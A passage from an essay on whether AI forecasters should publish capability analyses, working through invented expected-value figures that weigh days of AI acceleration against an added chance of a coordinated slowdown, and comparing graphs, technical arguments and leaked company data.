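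They decided against it because the slowdown was a real measurement, and because they might be wrong about what readers should conclude. Many of them believed that AI was advancing quickly. If they were overestimating its speed, hiding evidence against their own view would mislead everyone. But they expected many people to see only the graph, so they put as much context as they could into its title and subtitle, such as how experienced the programmers were and how few of them took part.

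METR learned this partly from how people misread its graph of task lengths. The paper discussed the graph's limits at length, but METR wished it had been clearer about them in the shorter blog post.

Cotra asked her readers not to pass on the graph by itself. METR assumed that readers would, which is the safer assumption. A forecaster could plan for this too by writing "10% by 2027, 50% by 2031, 90% by 2060" across the top of her graph and putting the reason she is worried directly underneath. A journalist could still print only "2027", but would have to leave out more to do so.

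Including policy proposals with a forecast can also give readers something to do about it besides investing or racing. Kokotajlo and his coauthors published *AI 2027* without recommendations and released their plan fifteen months later, after Vance and many others had drawn their own conclusions. But people who dislike the proposals may dismiss the forecast as propaganda. METR says that it generally puts accuracy first, even when this reduces its influence, though there can be a place for advocacy.

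### A worked decision

A forecaster can compare her options by asking how many days each would cost and how many it might gain. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that publishing her analysis would bring transformative AI forward by 2.6 days, the time that a lasting 1% rise in computing power saves when computing power grows fourfold each year. Suppose it would also add one percentage point to the chance that governments and companies agree to slow AI down for a year. The expected gain is

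0.01 × 365 = 3.65 days,

so publication comes out ahead by 3.65 − 2.6 = 1.05 days.

It doesn't take much to reverse this. If the chance of a slowdown rises by only half a point, the gain is about 1.8 days and she should keep the analysis private. The same is true if the slowdown would last six months instead of a year. If publication speeds AI up by 4 days instead of 2.6, she loses about a third of a day overall. With the original acceleration, the break-even point is

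2.6/365 = 0.71 percentage points.

She could not learn from any survey or historical comparison whether her report would add 0.6 or 0.8 points to the chance of a slowdown. The report might also make a slowdown less likely by convincing a government that it has to win a race. If there is a 70% chance that it adds a point and a 30% chance that it subtracts one, the average gain is 0.4 points, or about 1.5 days, which is too little to justify publication.

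The calculation also treats a day of slowdown as worth exactly as much as a day lost to acceleration. More generally, if *a* is the number of days lost, *q* is the added chance of a one-year slowdown and *v* is the value of a day of slowdown compared with a day lost, she should publish if

365 × *q* × *v* > *a*.

A slowdown would probably come later than most of the analysis's other effects. If each later day is worth twice as much, as Christiano guessed, the gain rises to 7.3 days. But Chan and colleagues point out that safety is harder to measure than capabilities, so AI may speed up safety research less. They also note that human institutions may not speed up along with AI. A parliament gets about as much done in a day in 2028 as in 2026, so the later day may be worth no more to it.

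Days of slowdown can also be worth less. If companies keep buying chips during the year and then use them all at once, they may regain some of the lost time. If they regain 40% of it, her expected 3.65 days shrink to 2.2, less than she gave up. And if only American companies slow down, a day of slowdown might mostly shorten their lead.

She should also compare publication with options other than silence. A private briefing, for example, might lose half a day but raise the chance of a slowdown by 0.8 percentage points. The net gain would then be about 2.4 days, more than twice that of full publication. This estimate depends on whether officials can arrange a slowdown without public pressure, and on whether they would instead use the forecast to argue for a crash programme.

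Because nobody can withdraw a forecast once it is public, asking other people first has some value. Suppose the forecaster thinks publication is equally likely to add 0.4 points or 1.6. The average is one point, so publishing immediately is worth 1.05 days. If trusted reviewers could tell her which figure is right, she would publish only if it were 0.4, which would gain 3.24 days. Her expected gain would then be half of that, or 1.62 days, which is 0.57 more than from publishing immediately, before subtracting any loss from waiting. Real reviewers would know much less, but even a vague opinion from someone who has worked in government could be more useful than another month spent improving the model.

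### A graph, an argument and a leak

The same test gives different answers for different parts of an analysis. The invented memo from the beginning contained a public trend, an argument for combining two techniques, and an engineer's leak that the combination had worked at his company. Suppose the engineer had also revealed how much faster the company's research was moving overall. The table gives invented figures for the effect of publishing each item by itself.

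| What she publishes | Days lost | Added chance of a one-year slowdown | Expected days gained | Net effect in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of the public trend | 0.2 | 0.2 points | 0.7 | +0.5 |
| Argument for combining the techniques | 3 | 0.2 points | 0.7 | −2.3 |
| Leaked result of the experiment | 12 | 0.5 points | 1.8 | −10.2 |
| Leaked figure for the company's overall speed | 2 | 1.5 points | 5.5 | +3.5 |

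Publishing the trend graph does little harm because developers already have the data. But its benefit depends on people seeing the warning along with the curve. If most people see only the curve and the chance of a slowdown rises by just 0.03 points, the gain is about a tenth of a day, and even this small harm outweighs it.

Publishing the technical argument would speed up AI development by an expected 3 days, assuming the combination has a one in four chance of working and would save developers 12 days if it did. The argument would change very few legislators' minds. The forecaster would do better to show it privately to someone who can check it, and publish the date that the trend supports without it.

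The leaked experiment removes the uncertainty, so the time lost rises to the full 12 days. To justify releasing it, she would need to think that doing so made a slowdown 3.3 percentage points more likely. The figure for overall speed is more like METR's main conclusion about Anthropic, which was useful to governments but gave rivals little to copy.

The table leaves out how a leak affects future evidence. If the engineer's employer finds out, he could lose his job, and other companies may stop recording such figures or letting staff see them. If that prevents an even better disclosure next year that would have been worth 5 days, the leak does more harm than good. She might therefore take the figure to an evaluator or a regulator who can ask the company for it directly and check that the engineer got it right.
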